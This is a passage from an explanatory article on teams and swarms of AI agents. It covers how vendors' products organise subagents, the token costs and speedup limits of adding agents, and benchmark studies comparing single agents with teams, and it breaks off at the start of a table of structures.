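# Teams and swarms of AI agents: organising them, having them check one another, and judging what they produce

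## What a team of AI agents is

A team of AI agents is a group of AI systems that work together on one job for one user. Each member runs on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and handles its own part of the job, usually at the same time as the others. Programmers use such teams to write and review software, and researchers use them to search the web and work on problems in mathematics. A team may have three members or several thousand. The common term "multi-agent system" is older and also covers agents that serve different people, such as personal assistants that bargain with one another on behalf of their owners.

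A busy team of agents looks impressive, which makes it harder than it sounds to tell whether more agents produce more useful work or only more activity. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026), a software engineer's guide to one of these products, describes developers who spent more time configuring their agents than thinking about what they were building.

### Agents, tokens and context windows

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal someone has given it. On its own, a language model can only answer with text. *The complete guide to Google Antigravity* (Copes, 2026) describes how Google's coding tool Antigravity puts the model in a loop and gives it tools to read and edit files, run commands, search the web and drive a browser. On each pass through the loop, the model takes in what has happened so far, picks an action and receives the result. The loop stops when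 the job is finished or the model needs the user.

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. An agent's window fills up quickly, since the request, the plan, every page it opens and every error message go into it. In June 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, described a research system with a window of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words. The system cut off any text beyond that limit.

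### One job from request to answer

Suppose a parent asks for a comparison of the safety records of five child car seats. A single agent would look up the seats one at a time. In a team, the agent that receives the request becomes the lead agent, which splits the job, assigns the parts and combines the results. It first works out what the comparison needs, perhaps each seat's recalls and crash-test results for the past six years. Anthropic's lead agent then saves its plan outside the context window so that the plan isn't lost if the window overflows. This detail comes from Willison's *Anthropic*, a programmer's commentary that quotes the company's account at length.

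The lead then starts five subagents, one for each seat. Each has its own context window and a written brief. Anthropic found that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The brief for the first car seat might read, "Find every recall since 2020 in the regulators' databases. Give the date, the defect and the number of units affected. Ignore customer reviews, and do not research the other four seats." The output format deserves more care than it usually gets, because five reports that cover different years and sort defects differently will not fit into one table.

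Each subagent now runs its own loop of searching and reading. Suppose the material on each seat comes to 60,000 tokens. All five seats together come to 300,000, too much for one 200,000-token window, but each subagent can easily handle its share and send the lead a summary of perhaps 1,000 tokens. The lead then writes the comparison from about 5,000 tokens of summaries. Each brief the lead sends and each summary it receives is a handoff, the passing of work or information from one agent to another.

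When all five reports are in, the lead compares them. If the fourth has no crash-test result, the lead can start another subagent or run the search itself. Then it writes one answer. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works the same way. *Subagents*, OpenAI's guide to the feature, includes an example prompt that has six agents review one proposed code change, each covering a different concern, such as security, bugs or unreliable tests. Codex waits for all six before it returns a combined response. OpenAI also gives developers a smaller version, in which two subagents each examine one software release and the result is a single labelled summary.

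Splitting work among agents can itself go wrong. Anthropic's early agents sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic corrected this mainly by rewriting the agents' instructions.

### Three arrangements with one name

The car-seat job used subagents that report to a lead. Vendors also apply "multi-agent" to two other arrangements. *Agenten-Teams* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for software developers, distinguishes the arrangements by who directs the agents, how many agents are usual and what the agents return.

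| | Subagents | Agent team | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who steers | The lead agent, step by step | A lead agent, while the members also message one another | A script or a planning agent |
| Usual number | A handful | Three to five to start with | Dozens to hundreds, occasionally thousands |
| What the user gets | One answer, which the lead writes from the summaries | The lead's combined answer, plus direct access to each member | Results for each part of the job, which the script or planner collects |

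Ordinary subagents communicate only with the lead. If the subagent working on the first car seat finds that a recalled buckle came from a supplier that also serves the second seat's manufacturer, it can include this in its report, but the subagent working on the second seat will not know unless the lead passes it on. In an agent team, the first agent can message the second directly.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run several sessions as a team. According to Anthropic's manual for the feature, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each teammate is a separate session with its own context window and a mailbox, a small file on the user's computer to which the others write. The team shares a task list, and no teammate can claim a task that depends on another until the other is complete. A teammate that finishes early claims the next available task. The software uses file locking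 during each claim so that two teammates cannot take the same task.

Anthropic recommends teams for work in which the members should argue. In one example, five teammates investigate rival explanations for a software fault and try to disprove one another's theories. Anthropic says a single agent tends to find one plausible explanation and stop looking. That is a sensible reason to try a team, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support its further claim that the surviving theory is much more likely to be the true cause.

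In a swarm, the plan is often kept outside any agent's conversation. Anthropic offers this in Claude Code under the name "dynamic workflows", where an ordinary program, called a script, follows the plan instead of leaving the model to decide each step. The script might start one agent for each of 300 files, wait for the results and send each to a second agent for checking. It won't skip a file, and it won't stop halfway through as if the job were finished, which Anthropic lists among the known faults of team leads. An agent that does the planning can notice that the plan is bad, which a script can't, but it may also bring back the other faults of a team lead. In May 2026, Codex had an experimental feature that also worked from a script. The user supplied a spreadsheet, and Codex started one subagent per row and returned the results in another spreadsheet, with an error mark wherever an agent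 had failed to report. On a much larger scale, OpenAI put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics in September 2026.

Product names are a poor guide to these differences, and it is safer to ask who holds the plan and which agents can talk to each other. Osmani calls Claude Code's agent teams "swarms". Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*, the documentation page for a command in Antigravity, describes named agents that split a task and coordinate on a shared message board, with a verifier agent that checks the others' work. By the definitions used here, that is closer to an agent team. Claude Code's /batch command divides one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, as many as some swarms have.

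### Why use several agents, and what it costs

One reason is time. Five subagents can look up five car seats at once, so the user waits only for the slowest of them, plus the time the lead needs to plan and to combine the results. Anthropic reported that parallel work cut research time by up to 90% for complex queries. The lead ran three to five subagents at once and each subagent also used several tools at once, so the figure reflects both changes.

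A team of agents can finish a job faster than a single agent, but it uses more tokens in total. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 475*). Each of the four therefore used half as many as the single agent, and since they ran side by side, the job could in theory take half the time. Ord's general rule is that multiplying the number of agents by N helps only as much as giving one agent N^λ times as many tokens, where λ is below 1. In the four-agent case λ is about one half, because 4^0.5 = 2. For ten times as many agents, Ord puts the gain at three to five times, which corresponds to a λ between roughly 0.5 and 0.7. Economists call the same effect in human teams "stepping on toes". Part of the loss comes from coordination, because agents spend time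 and tokens dividing, communicating and merging work instead of doing it.

The other reason for using several agents is that each has its own context window, which helps even when everything would fit into one. Models become less reliable as a window fills with search results, test logs and abandoned attempts. OpenAI calls this "context rot" in its current guide to subagents. Osmani roughly estimates that a single agent gets perhaps 60% of the way through a complex change to a program before details from different steps start to blur. Subagents keep the clutter in their own windows, which leaves the lead's window free for requirements, decisions and the final answer.

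But separate context windows also keep agents from seeing information they need. A Claude Code teammate loads the project's standing instructions when it starts, but not the lead's conversation with the user. If the parent mentioned early on that the family car is an old model without modern anchor points, and the lead leaves this out of the briefs, no subagent will look for seats that fail in such cars. Information is also lost when subagents report back. A 1,000-token summary omits most of what the subagent read, and the lead cannot spot a dubious source on a page it never opened.

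According to Anthropic's figures from June 2025, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. These figures describe typical use rather than the same job done both ways, and they come from models that are now well over a year old. Cornelißen ranks subagents as the cheapest arrangement and swarms as the most expensive, but labels the ranking a judgment, not a measurement.

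### From role-play to ordinary products

In 2023 researchers built some of the first widely known teams, ChatDev and MetaGPT, by giving language models the roles of staff in a software company. In ChatDev, agents with titles such as chief executive, programmer and tester designed, coded and tested software by talking to one another. In MetaGPT, a product manager, an architect and engineers handed one another written documents, as staff might in a company with fixed procedures. The designers of both systems chose the roles in advance, whereas the lead agent in Anthropic's research system of June 2025 decided how to divide the work for each query and wrote the briefs itself. Willison had seen little reason to run several prompts when one good prompt would usually do, but he wrote that Anthropic's account of its system had changed his mind.

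During 2026 the makers of the main coding tools turned the idea into ordinary features. Claude Code gained agent teams in early February, after developers had found the unreleased feature in the program's code and built their own substitutes. According to *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI made subagents generally available in Codex on 16 March, by which time coding agents widely supported the pattern. Google had added /swarm to Antigravity by November, and on 13 November it presented /teamwork, which spreads a task over several agents, and /boost, a slimmer version for everyday programming. *Antigravity* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how /teamwork has agents try solutions in parallel and uses automatic checks, such as a test suite or a simulator, to determine which ones work.

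### What the products offer at the end of 2026

Some of these features are more mature than others. Subagents are a standard part of Claude Code and Codex. Agent teams in Claude Code were still experimental in late October, and Anthropic ships them switched off. A team cannot contain further teams, the lead cannot hand over its role, and after a user resumes an interrupted session, the lead may message teammates that no longer exist. Anthropic advises users to check whether a lighter option would be enough. Google labels /swarm a preview. For developers who build their own products, OpenAI has a test version of a service in which one root agent can start a tree of subagents, which message and wait for one another before the root agent writes the final answer.

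The more important change during the year was in who decides to use several agents. In May, Codex started subagents only when the user explicitly asked. By September it also did so when a project's instruction file called for it. In ChatGPT Work, where the agents run on OpenAI's computers, the highest setting, Ultra, by then allowed the model to delegate unasked whenever working in parallel would clearly improve speed or quality. Claude Code can also form a team unasked, though less deliberately. With agent teams switched on, any subagent the model names starts as a full teammate, so a user who wanted only a helper can end up paying for a team. Users can prevent this in both products. Codex has a setting that disables its multi-agent tools, and turning off agent teams in Claude Code makes named helpers start as ordinary subagents again.

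## Deciding whether one agent is enough

Some products now add agents without being asked, so a user needs to know when the extra agents are worth paying for. That depends on whether the job splits into independent parts, whether the material is too long for one context window, how much a faster answer is worth, and how well a single agent already does the job.

The car-seat comparison is easy to divide among agents, because nothing one agent learns about the first seat changes how another should research the second. A family holiday is harder to divide, because the flights depend on the dates and the hotel nights depend on the flights. Three agents that each handle one of these at the same time will probably make conflicting bookings.

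Work that involves writing is harder to split among agents than work that only involves reading. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, points out that every edit contains small unstated decisions, for example about style or how to handle an unusual input, and that parallel agents can make conflicting ones. Cognition says this is why most multi-agent setups let subagents read but not write. In its Claude Code manual, quoted by Cornelißen, Anthropic advises against using agent teams for sequential tasks, edits to the same file and work with many dependencies.

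Whether a job fits in one context window is mostly a matter of comparing the length of the material with the size of the window. The car-seat material was too long, so the job needed either several agents or one agent working in several sessions with notes in between. The value of speed depends on whether anyone is waiting for the result. To find out how well one agent does, the user has to try it on a few typical cases. This test is worth doing first, because a weak result often has a simpler remedy than a team.

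### How much time extra agents can save

Suppose a job takes one agent 100 minutes. A share *s* of it has to happen in sequence, such as the planning at the start and the combining at the end, and the agents divide the rest equally. Each agent beyond the first also costs a share *c* of the original running time in briefing, messages and merging. With *n* agents, the running time as a fraction of the single agent's is

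T(n) = s + (1 − s)/n + c(n − 1)

and the speedup is 1/T(n). Take s = 0.2 and c = 0.01, two values chosen only for illustration. Then 20 of the 100 minutes stay sequential, and each extra agent costs one minute.

| Agents | Sequential work | Shared work | Coordination | Total minutes | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 16 | 4 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 20 | 8.9 | 8 | 36.9 | 2.7 |
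| 20 | 20 | 4 | 19 | 43 | 2.3 |
| 80 | 20 | 1 | 79 | 100 | 1.0 |

The speedup peaks because each new agent saves less time than the one before but adds just as much coordination time. The second agent cuts the shared work from 80 minutes to 40. The tenth cuts it by less than a minute but adds a full minute of coordination, so the job gets slower. The speedup is greatest when the time saved by adding an agent equals the coordination time it adds, at n = √((1 − s)/c), which here is about nine agents. At 80 agents, the team takes as long as one agent would.

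If coordination took no time, the speedup would not peak and then fall as agents were added, but it would still have a limit. The 20 sequential minutes remain however many agents share the other 80, so the speedup can never exceed 1/s, or five. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who described it in 1967. The formula that includes coordination time is a rearrangement of the computer scientist Neil Gunther's Universal Scalability Law. Gunther wanted to explain why some database servers of the 1990s slowed down as they gained processors, and found that the processors were spending more and more time keeping one another's copies of the data up to date.

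*Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*, a programmer's 2026 essay, applies Gunther's law to coding agents. The programmer puts the sequential share at 12% and the coordination overhead at 3.2%, which gives a speedup of 2.29 with four agents and 2.20 with eight. These are one person's estimates, and the programmer calculated the figure for eight agents rather than observing it. The agents work on separate projects and hardly ever collide. The bottleneck is the programmer, who has to plan and review everything and loses time switching between agents.

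In practice it makes sense to stop adding agents well before the peak. Going from five agents to nine saves about three minutes out of 40, and four agents finish the job in the same 43 minutes as twenty. A user seldom knows *s* and *c* in advance, but reported speedups give some idea of them. In an announcement quoted by Willison, the makers of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 said a swarm cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5. Even if coordination took no time, that would be possible only if less than about 22% of the job were sequential, so the job must split very well.

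### Which jobs gain and which lose

A team of agents that finishes sooner is no use if its answer is worse than a single agent's. The broadest test of this is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Google and MIT. Its latest version covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a way of organising the agents and a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks). Kim and Liu (2026) summarise an earlier version with 180 configurations under the same title. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026).

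Kim and colleagues ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with five arrangements:

- **Single:** one agent does everything.
- **Independent:** several agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** a lead agent assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralized:** the agents debate as equals until they reach a consensus.
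- **Hybrid:** a lead directs the work, and the agents can also message one another.

All five had the same prompts, tools and total reasoning budget, so the members of a team had to share the budget that a single agent had to itself. For each benchmark, the table gives the single agent's average success rate, then the best and worst team results that Kim and colleagues report, as percentage changes relative to that rate. For example, a gain of 80.8% means that the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

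| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
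| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Across all six benchmarks the average change was −0.3%, but the average is almost no help in predicting whether a given job will benefit. The top and bottom rows differ in whether the work can be divided among agents. To judge a company merger, one agent can read the news and the regulators' statements, a second can read the company's official filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, and none has to wait for the others. In the Minecraft tasks, each step changes what the next one has to work with. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team sent one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, before a third did the crafting. Their messages used up tokens the agents needed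 for thinking.

Kim and colleagues found that an arrangement's inefficiency does more harm on tasks with many tools. They think this is because each agent's share of the token budget becomes too small to use the tools properly. The effect itself is uncertain, because it survives a correction for testing many hypotheses at once but not one that allows for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Teams did about as well as single agents on the office tasks, which involved 16 tools, the most of any benchmark. They did far worse than single agents in Minecraft, which involved only four. A long list of tools is a reason to test a team before relying on it, but the order in which the work has to happen matters more.

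Kim and colleagues also found that the number of turns (rounds of reasoning and reply) grows with roughly the 1.7th power of the number of agents. A single agent needed about 7 turns, and by their extrapolation a team of ten would need about 157. The speedup model assumes that each extra agent adds the same amount of coordination, so if running time grows as turns do, speedup peaks at a smaller team size than the model predicts. When the researchers tested teams of up to nine agents, one of Google's weaker models did best with seven, and a stronger one did best with fewer when its agents worked as equals.

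### The error figures

In the study's best-known result, Kim and colleagues put error amplification relative to a single agent at 17.2 times for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrids and 4.4 for centralized teams. Some later papers mistakenly credit these figures to other authors.

The amplification figures, including the factor of 17 for independent agents, are estimates of how much extra work failed coordination causes, based on token counts in the agents' logs. They don't show that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compare the rates at which tasks fail, the factors are about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, a factor of 1.2. Amplification has no significant effect on success once the other measurements are taken into account. The ranking is still plausible, since independent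 agents had nobody to catch their mistakes, but the large numbers are not a sound basis for estimating risk.

Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explains about 37% of the variation, or 41% with a measure of model ability based on the same benchmarks. The model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explain 36% on their own, so the measurements of coordination add very little. The formula is better at ranking the five arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of the left-out configurations, compared with 20% by chance, though these configurations came from benchmarks also used in the fitting.

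### Does the 45% ceiling hold?

A widely repeated rule of thumb from the same study is that adding agents makes results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The reasoning is sensible, since a good agent leaves little to improve while the coordination overhead stays the same, but the 45% figure is less reliable.

The ceiling comes from dividing two coefficients in the formula. The first, which measures the effect of adding agents, is 0.040, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true effect could be zero or negative, and the ceiling would change with it. The second, which measures how that effect shrinks as the single agent improves, is −0.236, and it is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for having only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call saturation their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes this stricter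 test doesn't establish a ceiling, because it shows only that success rates are higher on tasks where single agents already do well.

They also checked the rule on 16 pairings of a model with a benchmark and found that it gave the right direction in 15. This is encouraging, but each pairing had only 20 tasks and a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The comparison also used whichever of the four teams did best. The table above includes exceptions to the rule. Decentralized teams did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and centralized teams did much worse on command-line tasks, where it scored 34.4%.

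Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on about 7,950 simulated customer-service conversations about flights, shop orders and phone problems. Their team had a lead that talked to the customer, an agent that handled the database and an adviser on company policy. The team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 pairings of model and subject that passed basic checks, and tied in the other. In two pairings the single agent scored below 45%, so under the rule the team should have won, but it lost by 13 and 22 points. With no limit on its tokens, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent usually did.

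Yang and Shi acknowledge that the team's design was partly to blame for this. The lead made its plans without seeing the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and about three quarters of its orders to change a record were not carried out exactly as written. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not rerun the full experiment with it. The results also depended on which model played the customer. In the pairing closest to 45%, swapping that model turned a tie into a 10-point win for the team. So the results count against this team more than against teams in general. They still show that a weak single agent is not enough reason to add more agents, especially when there is only one conversation and little to do in parallel.

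### Fifty web applications

A test from October 2026 challenges the ceiling described above. *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, compares single agents with teams at building 50 web applications from written specifications. The company used OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In the team version, a lead agent could run up to five subagents at once. Tran, Nashold and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark, in which agents click through each finished application as a customer would. The score is the share of these tests that pass.

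This is a fairer test of current products than the Google study, because the models are much newer and the teams had no spending limit. Web applications also divide naturally into parts such as a database and an interface, although the parts must fit together at the end. Vals AI ran each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort | Score, alone → team | Difference in points (95% interval) | Cost per application | Typical minutes |
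|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, medium | 77.6% → 84.9% | +7.3 (+2.3 to +12.4) | $1.22 → $3.07 (2.5×) | 12.4 → 11.9 |
| Sol, maximum | 89.0% → 90.4% | +1.4 (−1.7 to +4.5) | $4.82 → $8.54 (1.8×) | 38.4 → 27.6 |
| Opus, medium | 91.5% → 91.2% | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.5) | $4.08 → $9.10 (2.2×) | 20.3 → 26.6 |
| Opus, maximum | 89.8% → 93.2% | +3.4 (−1.4 to +8.3) | $23.77 → $122 (5.1×) | 74.7 → 174.1 |

Only the first difference has strong statistical support. Its p-value is 0.005, meaning that a gap at least this large would turn up about once in 200 trials if the team made no difference, and it remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. The other three differences could easily be due to chance.

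The only team that clearly helped did so where a single agent already scored 77.6%, so a user who applied the supposed 45% ceiling would have rejected it. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, since Vals AI counts the tests an application passes and Kim and colleagues mostly count whole tasks. Even so, it seems better to ask what a single agent gets wrong, and whether more agents would fix it, than to look for a cut-off.

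Other changes may improve the score more than a team does. For Sol, raising a single agent's effort to maximum added 11.4 points, while using a team added 7.3. But the medium-effort team was cheaper than the maximum-effort single agent ($3.07 against $4.82) and took a third of the time, so it could be a reasonable choice for someone in a hurry. Changing the model could be better still, since Opus on its own at medium effort scored 91.5% for $4.08, while Sol's best team scored 90.4% for $8.54.

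Most of the extra money went on rereading the same text. Each subagent keeps the specification and its own work in its context window, and the software sends all of this to the model again at every step. In Opus's maximum-effort teams, the subagents typically reread 224 million tokens per application, compared with 55 million for a single agent.

The teams were not reliably faster either. Sol's lead handed out parts of the application within the first few minutes, and at maximum effort this cut the running time by about 28%. In the speedup model, five agents would save that little if about 65% of the job were sequential and coordination were free. Opus's lead first wrote a shared agreement on how the parts should fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves, each waiting for the previous one to finish. Agents that take turns don't speed up the work, and at maximum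 effort this team took more than twice as long as one agent.

Vals AI ran each of the eight setups only once, on one kind of work, and the two models used different supporting software, so the contrast between Sol and Opus may not come from the models alone. The scores also do not match those on the current public leaderboard, Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1*, where the top model scored 83.52% on 3 December.

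### When one agent only needs a reminder

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (November 2026) helps explain why a team sometimes beats a single agent at programming. Lyu, Yin and Zhang had agents build whole programs and scored them with tests the agents could not see. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points but cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

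On one of the two benchmarks, the agents rebuilt a program without seeing its code, but had a working copy to compare their version with. Subagents helped mostly on the hard tasks. In one of these, a tool for managing databases, a single agent running GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests, and with subagents it passed 77%. The single agent had fallen short mainly because it stopped as soon as its own checks passed. Lyu and colleagues then gave it one extra instruction, to try out the original program's commands and record the results before it started, and to check them all before it finished. With that instruction it passed 75%, at a fraction of the team's cost.

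The reminder is less necessary with newer models. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a single agent passed 88% of the tests on the same task without any special instruction, and adding subagents raised that by two points. A finding that teams help is therefore likely to go out of date quickly, and a user who set up a team last year has reason to try the job again with one agent.

Lyu and colleagues also kept some agents working for up to 20 hours of agent time on three hard tasks. A single agent with a very long conversation history tended to keep making small edits to the same code without improving it much. Passing its code to a series of new sessions, each starting with an empty conversation, sped up early progress on all three tasks. This gives the benefit of a fresh context window without the expense of a team, but it did not always close the gap with the team. On one task the single agent had put nearly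 all its code into one file, whereas the team had divided its code into modules, and the team ended clearly ahead even at equal cost. Where the single agent also wrote modules, the gap was small or the single agent did better.

### Why one agent often wins on an equal budget

A team that spends three times as much as a single agent should do somewhat better just because of the extra money. Testing whether collaboration itself helps requires giving the single agent the same budget. Many published studies instead compare a team of models with one model that answers once.

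Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies to see how much this matters. A simple way to use more computation with a single model is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. Of 123 comparisons in which a team beat a model that answered once, there were 53 in which the team did no better than the model when the model could answer repeatedly. In one set of results, from a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for five agents that debated and 74.7% for a plain vote among five answers. In this case the vote used the answers the five agents had given before they debated, so they would have done better to vote without debating.

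The extra rounds also use many tokens, because every agent must read what the others wrote. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, two rounds of debate among five agents use as many tokens as 20 separate answers, if each answer is about as long as the question.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect one agent to do well. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, two researchers at Stanford University, base it on a result from information theory called the data processing inequality. Call the correct answer Y, everything the single agent can see C, and the messages the agents in a team pass on M. The team writes its messages from the same material, so M depends only on C and perhaps some chance. The inequality then states that

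I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Put simply, a summary cannot contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. The proof of why this favours a single agent is short. An agent with all of C could always write the same messages for itself and then reason from them exactly as the team would. So if it makes the best possible use of what it has, it can't do worse than the team, and every handoff is a chance to lose something.

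Losing details in handoffs between agents matters most in multi-hop questions, where one fact leads to the next. To name the birthplace of the architect who designed a city's oldest library, agents have to find the library, then the architect, then the birthplace. If an early handoff omits that the library was rebuilt, later agents may research the wrong architect.

Tran and Kiela tested the argument on two sets of such questions with four models. They compared a single agent with five kinds of team at budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. At 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, compared with 37.9% for a team that worked through the steps one after another and 38.8% for a team that debated. At 10,000 tokens, the step-by-step team still trailed by about four points, but the debating team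 scored 42.0% and the single agent 42.6%, too close to tell apart. Teams did better at 100 tokens, where no arrangement had enough tokens to reason properly. On this evidence, a single agent matches or beats teams at most budgets, and the size of its lead depends heavily on the type of team.

### When the argument fails

The inequality applies to an agent that makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't. To test how much this matters, Tran and Kiela corrupted the text. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent stayed ahead. At 70%, the step-by-step team did clearly better, probably because working in stages helped it filter out the nonsense. Adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, a milder problem that is closer to everyday work, did not put the team ahead.

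The argument also assumes that the single agent can see everything the team sees. That isn't true of the car seats, where the material does not fit into one context window, or of any job in which agents search for different things. The subagents' reports then contain facts the single agent never had. Tran and Kiela tested only text questions, without tools or images, so their results are not evidence against a team such as Anthropic's research system, which beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own tests.

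Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states the condition more exactly. If all the agents start with the same evidence and nothing new comes in from outside, their messages cannot add information. The messages can only help the agents think harder about what they already have, which a single agent can also do. For the messages to add information, the agents must hold different evidence that bears on the answer. Even then the team may not do well, because the agents have to notice which of their facts matter, pass them on and combine them properly. In one experiment, each agent received only part of the evidence for a multiple-choice question, so the agents needed to share it, but the team scored below random guessing.

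Finally, the comparison holds the budget equal, but some users don't care about keeping it equal. Someone who needs an answer before a meeting may be willing to pay three times as much to get it in half the time. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, and the speedup model gives a rough idea of when it will work.

### Choosing

The table assumes that the user has already tried one agent on a few typical cases.

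| What the user finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| Each step depends on the one before | Use one agent |
| The parts are separate, but agents would have to edit the same files | Let subagents read and one agent write |
| The parts are separate and the material overflows one window | Use subagents, one for each part |
| The parts are separate, everything fits and somebody is waiting | Try three to five agents and time them against one |
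| The parts are separate, everything fits and nobody is waiting | Use one agent |
| All agents would see the same material and the answer is short | Ask one model several times and take the most common answer |
| One agent stops too early or makes careless mistakes | Tell it what to check, then try a fresh session, more effort or a better model, and only then a team |

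## Dividing the work and choosing a structure

Once a trial has shown that a job needs more than one agent, a good division splits it into parts that depend little on one another. Agents have to hand off whatever one part needs from another, and details get lost when they do.

Suppose a small museum wants a guide to an exhibition of 12 paintings. Dividing the job by painting works better than dividing it by activity. One agent researches and writes each entry, and the agents share only a template and a list of spellings. If one agent researched the artists, another traced past owners and a third wrote the text, every entry would depend on three agents. A simple way to test a division is to list what each part would need from the others. If two parts need more from each other than fits in a few lines, one agent should do both.

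### The task graph

A task graph is a chart of the tasks, with an arrow from each task to those that have to wait for it. Here is the museum's graph as a table, with invented times:

| Task | Has to wait for | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Nothing | 10 |
| 12 entries | The template | 30 each |
| Introduction | All 12 entries | 20 |
| 13 translations | The text to translate | 15 each |
| Final check | Everything else | 15 |

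One agent would need 600 minutes. The longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, takes 90 minutes: the template, an entry, the introduction, its translation and the final check. Adding agents cannot reduce the total time below that. If coordination took no time, 12 agents could finish in 90 minutes and six in about 130.

Changing the dependency graph often takes fewer resources than adding agents. If the curator starts by supplying notes that an agent can use to write the introduction, the longest chain of dependent tasks falls to 70 minutes.

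Some tasks can run in either order but not at the same time, such as two translations that both add words to one glossary. Intent, an open-source program for running many agents, marks these conflicts as well as the tasks that block others, according to *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from a November event. Intent also notifies the model when a finished task unblocks new ones, which helps keep the model from stopping too early.

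### Writing the brief

Each task then needs a brief that gives the goal, boundaries, sources, output format and a rule for when to stop. The stopping rule is easy to forget, and early agents at Anthropic often kept searching after they had found enough.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, the company's own account from June 2025, includes a good example of a bad brief. The lead agent told its subagents to "research the semiconductor shortage". One of them looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others did the same work on supply chains in 2025. A better brief for the subagent that covered 2021 might look like this:

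| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Goal | Explain which chips carmakers could not get in 2021 and how many vehicles this cost them. |
| Boundaries | Cover 2020 to 2022. Another agent is researching supply in 2025, so leave that out. |
| Sources | Start with carmakers' annual reports and industry statistics. Use news articles to find these, not to replace them. |
| Output | A table with the carmaker, the type of chip, the vehicles lost and the source, then at most 200 words of explanation. |
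| Stop | When two sources support each figure, or after 15 searches. List anything still missing. |

The limit of 15 follows the rules on effort that Anthropic later gave its lead agent. Finding a simple fact gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison gets two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents.

Putting numbers in instructions can also make agents do more. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that agents told to "generate many tasks" produced only a few, while agents asked for 20 to 100 tasks were much more ambitious. Lin, the engineer who ran the project, adds in *Towards self-driving codebases* that banning partial implementations worked better than reminding agents to finish.

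A brief should also say which documents each agent holds. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents could look up their colleagues in a directory. Whether an agent contacted a colleague depended mostly on whether its instructions named the documents the colleague held. Some agents reported a file as "not provided" when a colleague they had never contacted had it. These agents worked for different people and organisations and could not open one another's files, so the problem is probably smaller in a team with a shared folder.

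### Five structures

The task graph narrows the choice of structure, which determines who passes information to whom.

| Structure | How information flows | What it suits | How it typically breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
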